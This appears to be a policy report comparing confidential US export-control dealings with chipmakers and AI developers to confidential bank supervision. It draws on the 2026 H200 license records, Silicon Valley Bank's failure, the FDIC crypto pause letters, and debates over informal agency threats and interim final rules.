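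The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services exporters received. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same problem. The administration's defense is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory. But a company may not be agreeing freely when it pays the agency that can stop its sales, for the same reasons that made the request to OpenAI hard to classify. Harrell expected no lawsuit from the two companies, because they had agreed, but thought other exporters would sue if such fees became routine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggested that Congress might examine the government's authority to take the proceeds.

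The H200 tariff looks designed to avoid both objections. It applies to an import, and Nvidia owes it because the chips enter the country, regardless of what BIS charges for applications. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the top Democrats on the tax committees, still called the arrangement "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system" in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 12 November. They argue that the chips come to the United States only because Washington requires it before they can go to China, so the tariff is really a cut of the Chinese sale. They add that Section 232 exists to keep out threatening imports, but Trump used it to help sensitive goods leave.

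They are probably right about the purpose of the tariff, since Trump announced the 25 percent cut before there was a tariff to collect it. But the form still matters, because a tariff has a published rate and a legal basis that an importer can contest in court, while an official's "expectation" gives a court much less to examine.

### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license data for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The licenses were one subject of several inquiries into Nvidia that lawmakers had begun after reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang, who has since resigned. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) presents the release as the chairman's decision. But the law requires a determination by the full committee,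 and *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that members had voted for it. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

The documents include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications since December, and the companies had asked for 3,444,160, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). EconoTimes listed the larger buyers by supplier:

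| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These entries add up to 572,000 chips, about two-thirds of the total. They confirm the leaked limit of 75,000. The limit seems to have applied to each supplier separately, which the leak had missed, so ByteDance and Tencent could each obtain 150,000 chips by buying from both.

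Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and was not waving everything through "willy nilly". The ratio is right, but it measures how far BIS cut the quantities requested, not how many customers it turned away. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent in a single application, and BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for the company. An applicant that expects a cut also has reason to ask for more than it needs.

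The identity of the buyers drew the sharpest criticism. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31 percent of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said this cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, Bloomberg Law reported that the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. BIS could not have considered those listings, though the Pentagon may well have suspected the companies before listing them.

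Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected were smuggling fronts. Neither answered CNBC's requests for comment. Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales to them, but a week earlier Wyden and Neal, relying on reporting by The New York Times, had written that Commerce had approved buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses. According to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as "low".

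BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped", meaning that on 11 May it had granted permission and had no deliveries to record. The committee released the summary six months later, so chips could have reached China in the meantime. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told the same committee in July that "very few" chips had shipped and called the quantity trivial. By November Nvidia was reporting $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, and said it had since stopped shipping. The number of chips in China therefore lies between zero and 879,868, and the revenue is a better clue to it than the licenses.

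BIS responded that it had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" on both approvals and rejections, and that its decisions followed the published January rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). This fairly answers the charge that BIS hid the licenses from lawmakers, since the committee evidently had the figures, but the public could not check whether BIS had applied the rule to Tencent as strictly as to Baidu. Bessent said that the proper restrictions were in place, because an interim final rule issued that week had also curtailed Chinese companies' remote access to newer chips.

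### Reports of pressure on BIS staff

On the eve of the release, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

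Stanciuc's account includes no reply from Commerce. The closest is a BIS spokesperson's statement to CNBC that licensing involves "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That does not contradict the account, because an official can consult other departments and then overrule them. Overruling them is not improper in itself, since departments sometimes disagree and the licensing system has an appeal procedure for that reason. Judging the decisions would require knowing whether the departments objected on evidence, whether they had a real chance to appeal and what reasons Kessler gave. That information is in the protected files. The phrase "recent months" also makes it uncertain whether the reported pressure affected the approvals in the committee's documents, which end in May.

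An earlier Bloomberg investigation, which Tom's Hardware summarized, reported that BIS approvals were taking months. The agency had lost 101 employees, nearly a fifth of its staff, and Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself while telling companies to call him. The two reports are compatible, because an agency where one person handles nearly every file can be slow for most applicants and quick for the ones that person cares about. Outsiders cannot tell whether a quick approval reflects a policy priority or a favor.

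### Unpublished instructions to Chinese buyers

Beijing also controlled these sales without publishing its instructions. In August 2025, days after Trump announced the H20 deal, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work. Some notices asked companies to explain why they needed H20s when Chinese alternatives existed. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D.

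The H200 was treated the same way. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had been told not to let the chip in and that officials had instructed technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. By May, according to The Next Web, buyers were holding back because Beijing had told them to pause orders, while the State Council, China's cabinet, was conducting a review meant to reduce dependence on US chips. Beijing had still not formally approved imports, and Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast, as MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported. In November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong.

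Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the notices are not public. Beijing had voiced some of its concerns openly, summoning Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. It also wants customers for its own chipmakers. An unwritten pause probably suits Beijing better than a formal import ban, because officials can relax it for one company, or during trade talks, without admitting a change of policy. US officials use is-informed letters for similar reasons.

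A US license thus allowed Nvidia to make a sale that the Chinese government could block without notice. The Chinese instructions also make the American records harder to interpret. Beijing's pause on orders would have kept shipments just as low however lax the US license conditions were, but when Kessler called the shipments trivial in July, lawmakers might have taken that as a sign that the conditions were strict.

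## What does bank supervision show about governing in confidence?

Congress keeps export license files secret partly so that companies will be candid with BIS. It protects bank examiners' files for the same reason, and also because frightened depositors can make a bank fail in a day. US examiners have worked in confidence since at least the mid-19th century, and the public rarely sees what they write. Since 2023, the public has seen two sets of examiners' papers, one after a large bank failed and one after a lawsuit.

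### How examiners direct a bank

Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises the parent companies of banks and some banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, supervises many smaller banks with state charters. All three also write published rules, but supervision is a separate activity. Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer who represents banks, told the Senate in *Guidance, Supervisory Expectations, and the Rule of Law* (2019) that the government regulates many industries but supervises only banking.

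A 19th-century examiner checked a bank's loans and verified the cash in its vault. Today, according to the Federal Reserve, examiners of large banks combine periodic examinations with continuous monitoring. They meet managers as often as weekly, read internal risk reports and compare each bank's practices with those of similar banks.

The examiners then rate the bank under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash when it needs to) and sensitivity to market risk. Each component, and the bank as a whole, gets a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). Parent companies with more than $100 billion in assets have a separate scale that covers capital, liquidity and governance. A poor rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and borrowing costs, and can delay its applications to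 expand.

When bank examiners want something fixed, they write a finding. A matter requiring attention goes to the bank's board, and the Fed uses a matter requiring immediate attention for more urgent problems. If a problem persists, the agency can ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which normally stays private, or issue a formal order, which it normally publishes.

The OCC and FDIC state in a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that a bank must take corrective action in response to a supervisory finding, but that failing to do so is not by itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the main statutory ground for an order. Banks have other reasons to comply. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, explained that banks rarely appealed their ratings because the agency that gave them also heard the appeals, and because a bank's readiness to accept criticism counted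 toward its management score. Bankers also heard the warning that "examiners have long memories".

### The law behind the secrecy

US bank regulators call the information exchanged between a bank and its examiners "confidential supervisory information", and they define it broadly. The Fed's definition covers examination reports, anything derived from them, and documents that a bank prepares for the Fed's use. The OCC's definition covers any record it obtains while supervising banks.

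Three laws protect this material. One makes it a crime for examiners to disclose what they find. The eighth exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which the banking regulators drafted themselves, covers anything "contained in or related to" examination reports. Neither law stops a bank from publishing the report on its own examination, so the agencies rely on a third, a general law against stealing government property. They claim to own the reports, so in their view a banker who discloses one without permission commits a felony.

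A bank may be barred from showing supervisors' findings about it to a company it wants to merge with, or from using them to defend itself when another regulator accuses it of breaking a rule. An is-informed letter carries no comparable ban. Nvidia told its shareholders about the 2022 letter within days, and Anthropic announced the June 2026 letter the same evening.

### Runs, candor and early repair

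A bank lends out its depositors' money for years, but they can ask for it back at any time. If enough of them do, the bank has to sell assets quickly at low prices, so even a sound bank can fail if people think it is unsound. Tahyar counted nine American panics between 1819 and 1933, before the one in 2007–08. An examiner who published a low rating could set off a run and cause the bank to fail.

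The internet has made this argument stronger. According to the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023, and its managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together, the withdrawals would have been about 85 percent of its deposits. Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight days in 2008. Supervisors had one night to respond to the run in 2023, compared with at least a week in 2008.

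Secrecy also helps examiners learn about a bank. A bank has good reason to hide a weakness from an examiner who will publish it, and an examiner who expects shareholders' lawyers to read a report will write it more cautiously. One court described supervision as a process of comment and response that "depends vitally upon the quality of communication" between bank and agency. Reports also contain blunt judgments about whether particular borrowers will repay, and those borrowers never agreed to have them published.

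Defenders of the system also argue that private criticism lets a bank fix a problem before it harms anyone, while a public accusation would give the bank a reason to dispute the finding before fixing the problem. This is the hardest claim to test because problems that examiners catch early leave no public trace.

### What the critics want opened

Tahyar accepts most of the case for secrecy but objects to how much it now covers. In her account, the agencies used the 1960s exemption to extend confidentiality far beyond the old examination report, while supervision grew into a way of making economic policy. She calls the result "secret lore". One example is the private agreement that the Fed typically requires when it finds a financial company no longer "well managed", which can limit the company's activities. A study of 60 such companies from 2005 to 2017 found that nearly all told investors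 they were well capitalized, but many did not mention whether they were well managed.

Peter Conti-Brown, who has co-written a history of bank supervision, argued in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* that this secrecy harms customers, investors and historians. Customers do not learn that examiners have caught their bank cheating them, and investors do not learn facts that any other public company would have to disclose. Agency lawyers told him that the law barred them from releasing some records more than a hundred years old, and the agencies had deliberately destroyed others. His proposed remedies ranged from abolishing confidential supervisory information as a category to publishing final ratings or redacted reports. The most modest was to preserve everything and release it after a delay, as the Fed does with its interest-rate deliberations after five years.

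Publishing ratings after a delay is the best of these ideas, because depositors are unlikely to start a run over a ten-year-old rating. Publishing current ratings would be riskier, although agencies already publish formal orders against banks, and this has not made runs routine.

The legal attack came from Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, two lawyers with banking backgrounds and a former Treasury official, who say they usually disagree. Their paper, *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, traces the claim of ownership back to at least 1943. The agencies repeated it in their first freedom-of-information regulations in 1967, without explanation or public comment. The OCC first cited the theft law in 1974. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court distinguished the government's power as a regulator from its rights as an owner, and held that the federal fraud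 laws protect only those rights. Prosecutors then dropped a case against an FDIC employee who had taken confidential plans for winding up large banks. The trial judge had already found that she deprived the agency only of the thumb drives.

The paper concludes that supervisory information is not property at all. That may be right, but the theft law also mentions "any record", so a prosecutor could still try to treat the report itself as stolen. The paper's point about accountability does not depend on whether the information or the report counts as property. Some critics think examiners are too close to the banks, and others think examiners use confidentiality to pursue their own political aims. Outsiders cannot find out whether either criticism is true.

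### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and it invested them in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

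The Fed was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, along with more than two dozen confidential documents. The Fed regarded these documents as its own property, so that claim did not prevent it from releasing them.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The Fed had issued 54 since 2019. Six of the open findings concerned liquidity, and examiners had sent those in November 2021, sixteen months before the run. Thirteen concerned information technology and data, such as who had access to which systems. Only one concerned interest rates, and it dated from November 2022.

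According to the review, the bank did not fix its problems in time despite these findings, which its board often treated as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. In three successive annual examinations, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk but communicated them only as advice. They did not downgrade the bank's ratings until August 2022, and even then they rated its parent company's liquidity satisfactory. They spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, which they had not delivered when the bank failed.

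Officials disagree about why. Barr's review blamed a consensus-driven culture and a shift in policy under his predecessor, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In her speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman (2026), blamed an "ever-expanding scope of unfocused activities" that led examiners to overlook the serious risks. A witness had similarly argued, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), that examination had come to resemble management consulting.

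Thirteen of the findings concerned technology and one concerned interest rates, which fits Bowman's complaint. The liquidity findings fit Barr's, since examiners identified that problem early and then failed to insist on a solution. The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly agreed with both, concluding that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and that examiners should have looked harder at the effect of rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

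None of these accounts lists secrecy as a cause of the failure. It may still have contributed, because outsiders could not press the bank or its examiners about findings that stayed open for years. Publishing them in late 2022, when the bank's securities had lost much of their value, might well have triggered the run sooner. Publishing the liquidity findings in November 2021 would have been much safer, since the bank could still have sold most of its securities without ruinous losses. Secrecy is therefore most useful once a problem is severe, when supervisors have already missed their best chance to use publicity.

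The failure also exposed a cost of confidentiality that has nothing to do with runs. After the 2008 crisis, the Fed drafted one internal study of its supervision, and its New York branch commissioned another. The Federal Reserve now says they found that supervisors identified deficiencies without demanding swift correction and that a consensus-driven culture caused delay. The findings of 2023 were similar. Neither study was formally completed, and both circulated mostly inside the Fed. Publishing a general study of how examiners behave would not have caused a bank run.

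### The crypto pause letters

The second set of papers consists of letters from the FDIC to banks it supervised. In 2022 some of these banks wanted to let customers buy cryptocurrency, and the agency asked them to wait. The public learned the letters' contents because History Associates, a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase, sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

One of the letters that the FDIC (2025) released, dated 21 October 2022, shows how such a request worked. The bank had first told the FDIC in May 2021 that it planned to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin through a mobile app. It gave the agency updates and documents in April and June 2022, and reported in August that it had started testing. In October the FDIC sent another list of questions and began an examination. Its regional director then asked the bank to "refrain from providing this service to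 its customers" until the agency finished its review.

The letter set no deadline for the review, cited no rule against the service and did not find that the bank had done anything unsafe. It said the bank could not disclose the letter "in any manner". Since the agency had only asked the bank not to launch the app, the bank could presumably have launched it anyway, but it would have done so while the same agency was examining it.

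The FDIC also addressed the subject publicly on 7 April 2022, when it asked all the banks it supervised to notify it of crypto activities and described a process for giving them feedback. By then it had already begun sending private letters. In testimony to a House committee, Coinbase (2025) cited a pause letter dated 11 March. The April notice did not tell banks that the FDIC was asking others to pause their plans.

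Coinbase had a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells the services that the letters delayed. But the FDIC's inspector general had already criticized the agency in October 2023 for setting no timetable for its reviews and not telling banks what would end them.

The FDIC had good reasons to be cautious. Three weeks after the October letter, the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, owing its customers billions of dollars. A bank that had just launched a crypto app would have had many unhappy customers. The agency could also argue that it had to review each plan separately because each bank had different partners and controls.

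None of this explains why the letters had to be secret. Depositors have little reason to run when a regulator asks their bank to delay an app that customers cannot use yet. The letters contained some commercial information, but the FDIC blacked out names to protect it. The agency released one set in early January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In March, under new leadership, it told the firm's lawyer that it had reissued a February batch with fewer redactions and had finished its search for pause letters. If the agency was in effect telling banks to stay out of crypto until further notice, it could have said so in a short public statement to every bank, and the industry could have objected.

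### What the agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's regulators agreed with much of this criticism and have published more about how they supervise. They have also made it harder for examiners to issue findings.

The Fed published its principles for examiners for the first time in late 2025 and replaced them with stricter ones on 1 May 2026. According to PwC's *Fed supervisory principles, final small business data rule and more* (2026), examiners must now determine in good faith that a problem, if not fixed promptly, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, unless the finding rests on harm that has already happened. They need evidence that their estimates are plausible. When a bank reports a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally treat it as an observation, which does not require formal remediation.

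The OCC and FDIC wrote their test into a regulation after a notice in October 2025 that drew 36 comments. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners may issue a finding if an imprudent practice has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause it under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

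Opponents of the rule told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait too long to act. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. They also argued that examiners could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problems under the new standard, because in 2022 they could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable. That is true, but the Fed's examiners could have written such a finding under the old, looser standard and did not do so until November 2022. A stricter standard would not have made them act sooner. It might have spared them some of the thirteen findings on technology, but that would have helped only if they had spent the time saved on interest rates.

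A change to ratings is harder to reconcile with the lessons of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments*, the Fed finished revising its ratings for large bank holding companies on 5 November 2025. Previously, a company lost its "well managed" status if it fell short on any one of the three components. It now keeps that status with a single Deficient-1, the milder of the two failing grades. In August 2022, the Fed gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent a Deficient-1 for governance and passing grades for capital and liquidity. Under the new system, the company would have counted as well managed seven months before it collapsed.

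The agencies also stopped using reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity about a customer or business will hurt a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) records that the Fed has removed it from supervision, and the OCC and FDIC rule excludes reputational harm unrelated to a bank's finances. Bowman said that officials had misused the concept against politically disfavored activities. Whether or not such misuse was common, combining a vague standard with secret findings was bad. An examiner could press a bank to drop a lawful customer, much as New York's regulator allegedly pressed insurers over the National Rifle Association, and the customer might never learn why it lost its account.

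The changes to confidentiality itself are smaller. Bowman argued that the definition is so broad that banks hesitate to share information with each other about fraud and cyberattacks, and that secrecy can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors". She said the Fed was considering exemptions for particular uses. In June 2026 the FDIC's *FIL-32-2026* (2026) announced a proposal to let banks show supervisory information to their lawyers, auditors and affiliates, and in some cases to merger partners, without asking first. The Fed has published one of its manuals for supervising the largest banks and promised others. The OCC released its manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

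Findings and ratings remain confidential under all of these measures. The measures have moved bank supervision from secret rules toward public rules applied confidentially, as in export licensing. A bank can now read the test its examiner must apply, but neither the bank nor the public can check whether examiners applied it the same way to a competitor.

### Banks and AI companies

Officials could cite banking as a respectable precedent for private dealings with AI developers. The table compares the two as of late 2026.

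| | Bank supervision | Federal interventions in AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statutes giving examiners regular access to banks | Export control law and a voluntary executive order |
| Contact | Continuous, with regular ratings | Letters and requests around particular releases |
| Standard | Published | Testing threshold classified; framework unpublished |
| Measures short of a ban | Observation, finding, private agreement, formal order | Mainly requests |
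| Can the company disclose it? | Not without permission, according to the agencies | Yes, in the known cases |
| Review after a failure | Inspector general must report if the insurance fund suffers a material loss | None required |

The most important difference between bank supervision and Commerce's dealings with Anthropic is regular contact. An examiner who has followed a bank for years knows what is normal there and can raise a small worry without threatening the business. Commerce had no such relationship with Anthropic. When Amazon reported the jailbreak, officials went from a first demand to a binding letter within a day, and the letter took both models offline. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners made the opposite mistake, taking seven months over a document that would only have been an informal agreement. Having a range of responses, from mild to severe, does not guarantee that officials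 will choose well, but those dealing with Anthropic had hardly any to choose from.

This also weakens the argument from candor, because confidentiality encourages honesty only if a company also knows roughly what will happen after it reports a problem. A bank that admits a problem can usually expect a private finding and time to fix it, and the Fed's new principles reward it for speaking up. An AI developer that reports a jailbreak has no such assurance. Under the third letter to Anthropic, the company must tell the government about malicious activity, and Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change.

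The argument that confidentiality helps prevent bank runs barely applies to AI. An AI model has no depositors, and a customer who leaves for a competitor does not make the model worse for those who stay. Bad news could hurt a developer's share price or sales, but that is true of most companies, and securities law generally requires them to disclose such news.

AI developers and banks share a reason for secrecy, which is that publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. A list of Silicon Valley Bank's open findings on access controls and unrepaired vulnerabilities would have helped a hacker in 2022, whatever its effect on depositors. The OCC and FDIC rule allows findings on such weaknesses when they could cause serious financial harm, and gives unsupported operating systems and poor software patching as examples.

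The need to keep a flaw secret usually ends when someone fixes it. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, so its new classifier protected every user at once when Fable 5 returned. After that, Commerce had much less reason to withhold its assessment of the jailbreak, except for any parts that revealed intelligence sources or testing methods. Fixes take longer for a model that users have downloaded, because the developer cannot change their copies, and longer still for a weakness in widely used cryptography, which thousands of organizations may have to replace.

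## Does secrecy help a regulator act against fast-moving companies?

Most of the benefits that officials claim for private letters to chipmakers and AI developers come from speed or from addressing a single company, and an agency could have both and still publish the letters. These officials have no bank runs to prevent, so they usually defend confidentiality by arguing that a regulator must act as fast as the companies it regulates and that a private letter is its fastest tool.

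### The argument for informal warnings

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that legal scholars were wrong to treat regulators' threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. He wrote that rules suit settled industries, where the facts are clear enough, but that an informal warning can work better than a law when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear and keep changing.

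Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, quotes Wu's reasoning to rebut it. Wu argues that if an agency makes a rule too early, it writes its guesses into a law that may last for years, and lawsuits over the rule prolong the uncertainty. If the agency waits, it gives up any public say while industry practices are forming. Wu thinks a warning avoids both problems because it is quick, flexible and usually easy to take back. He meant statements without legal force, which a company could ignore to find out whether the agency was serious.

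Wu's examples are informal but hardly secret. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, set out four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected broadband companies to respect. Wu's other example is a "secret letter" in which the Federal Trade Commission warned retailers that clothing sold as bamboo might really be rayon. But Brito's notes cite a copy of the letter on the agency's website, and Wu himself cited a list of the recipients.

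The essay therefore gives little support for keeping a warning secret. Its argument also applies better to the government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 than to the letter to Anthropic, which Anthropic could not lawfully ignore.

Defenders of non-public letters, including some officials, also argue that a letter can take effect within hours, before buyers can stockpile. They say it can be tailored to one company's circumstances and can address a dangerous flaw without publicizing it. A letter is also easy to withdraw, they say, if officials were wrong or circumstances change.

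### The replies of Noah and Brito

Lars Noah, another law professor, had taken the opposite view in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). Wu argues against this view and quotes Noah as an example of it. Noah called threats an "intractable problem" because officials with that much discretion are so difficult to control.

Brito draws on a later article by Noah about the Food and Drug Administration's warning letters. These letters accuse a company of a violation and set a deadline for correcting it, and in some cases the agency advised government purchasers not to deal with the company in the meantime. If the company sued, the agency argued that the dispute was not yet ready for a court. A drug maker that tested the threat, as Wu says it can, might lose its largest customer before a judge considered the accusation.

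Brito, writing at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called the choice Wu posed between a premature rule and doing nothing a false dilemma. An agency can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it if it lacks facts, and it can use the emergency procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act if it lacks time. Officials who know too little about an industry to write a rule for it may also threaten the wrong company, and Brito expects such mistakes to do more harm when the industry is moving fast.

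His case study is Maxfield & Oberton, which sold small, powerful magnets as a desk toy and, in his account, went out of business because of threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The example is mixed because children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, so the commission had good reason to hurry.

Brito is right that a shortage of facts is a poor reason to act in private. In the June 2026 case, outsiders could examine the government's judgment of the Fable 5 jailbreak only because Anthropic made the dispute public. If Commerce had announced its concern first, independent researchers might have told it within days whether weaker models could do the same things.

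But emergency procedures do not address Wu's worry about rules that outlast the facts behind them. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. An expiry date would be a better answer to Wu, and BIS has used one before. One amendment in the chip rules it published in October 2023 was effective only from 17 November 2023 to 1 January 2026.

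Wu accepts that agencies can abuse threats, and he lists uses he considers presumptively abusive, including attempts to avoid explicit limits set by Congress. The government's "expectation" of 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue may be one such attempt, given ECRA's limits on license fees.

### A letter, an interim final rule and ordinary rulemaking

The three routes to a binding control differ both in how fast they work and in who knows about the control.

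| Route | Time to take effect | Who knows before it binds? | Who knows once it binds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | Usually many months | Everyone | Everyone |
| Interim final rule | As soon as the agency publishes it, unless it sets a later date | Officials, and anyone who sees a leak or an advance copy | Everyone |
| Is-informed letter | As soon as BIS notifies the company | Officials | Officials and the recipient, until someone speaks |

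BIS is exempt from notice-and-comment rulemaking, so its real alternative to a letter is an interim final rule. The banking agencies' new rule on supervisory findings, which did go through notice and comment, took about thirteen months from notice to effect, and that would be far too slow to stop a shipment of chips.

A recent example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies that could not import the best AI chips had been renting time on them in data centers abroad. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,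 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies if the required reports are filed.

BIS put the text on public display on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when the *Federal Register* published it on 19 November. Comments are open for 60 days, until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments already on their way can qualify for a 30-day exemption. Data centers already serving the affected customers have 90 days to get a license to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping prior notice and comment.

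Companies had three days' official warning of the rule, which a letter would have avoided. A letter would also have taken less time to draft than the 132-page rule, because it can name a company and a product, while a rule has to define chips, data centers and customers for everyone. The time saved in drafting comes from the letter's narrow scope, so BIS would still save it if it posted each letter online immediately.

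Publication also brought in information quickly. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster told clients that BIS had made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center arrangements. The firm also advised them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites. A company that received a private letter could raise similar points with BIS, but only about its own business.

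BIS does not always act as fast as an interim final rule allows. Its 2023 chip rules appeared in the *Federal Register* on 25 October but did not take effect until 17 November. The AI Diffusion Rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it was published, but according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May.

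Procedure also does not explain why the gap over rented chips stayed open for so long. BIS's cloud opinions had publicly left rented computing power outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". BIS may have doubted its power over cloud services, a question that the Remote Access Security Act, still waiting in the Senate, would settle. But the November rule controls the chips that go into the data center, and BIS already had power over chips.

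The delay more likely happened because the government had not made up its mind, and a letter would have needed the same decision. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS's announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

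### Stockpiling before the H20 restriction

The risk of stockpiling is the best practical argument for surprise, and the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip is the best available test of it. On 11 April 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote to Commerce that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese firms had rapidly ordered about $16 billion of H20s, a figure it took from a 2 April report in The Information. The group urged BIS to restrict the chip before Nvidia could fill the orders. BIS had already told Nvidia about the restriction on 9 April, but Nvidia did not announce it until 15 April.

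Keeping the BIS letter secret could not have prevented these orders, because buyers placed them before BIS sent it. They could expect a restriction without a leak because, according to the group's letter, the administration had already signaled in earlier statements that it intended to restrict the chip.

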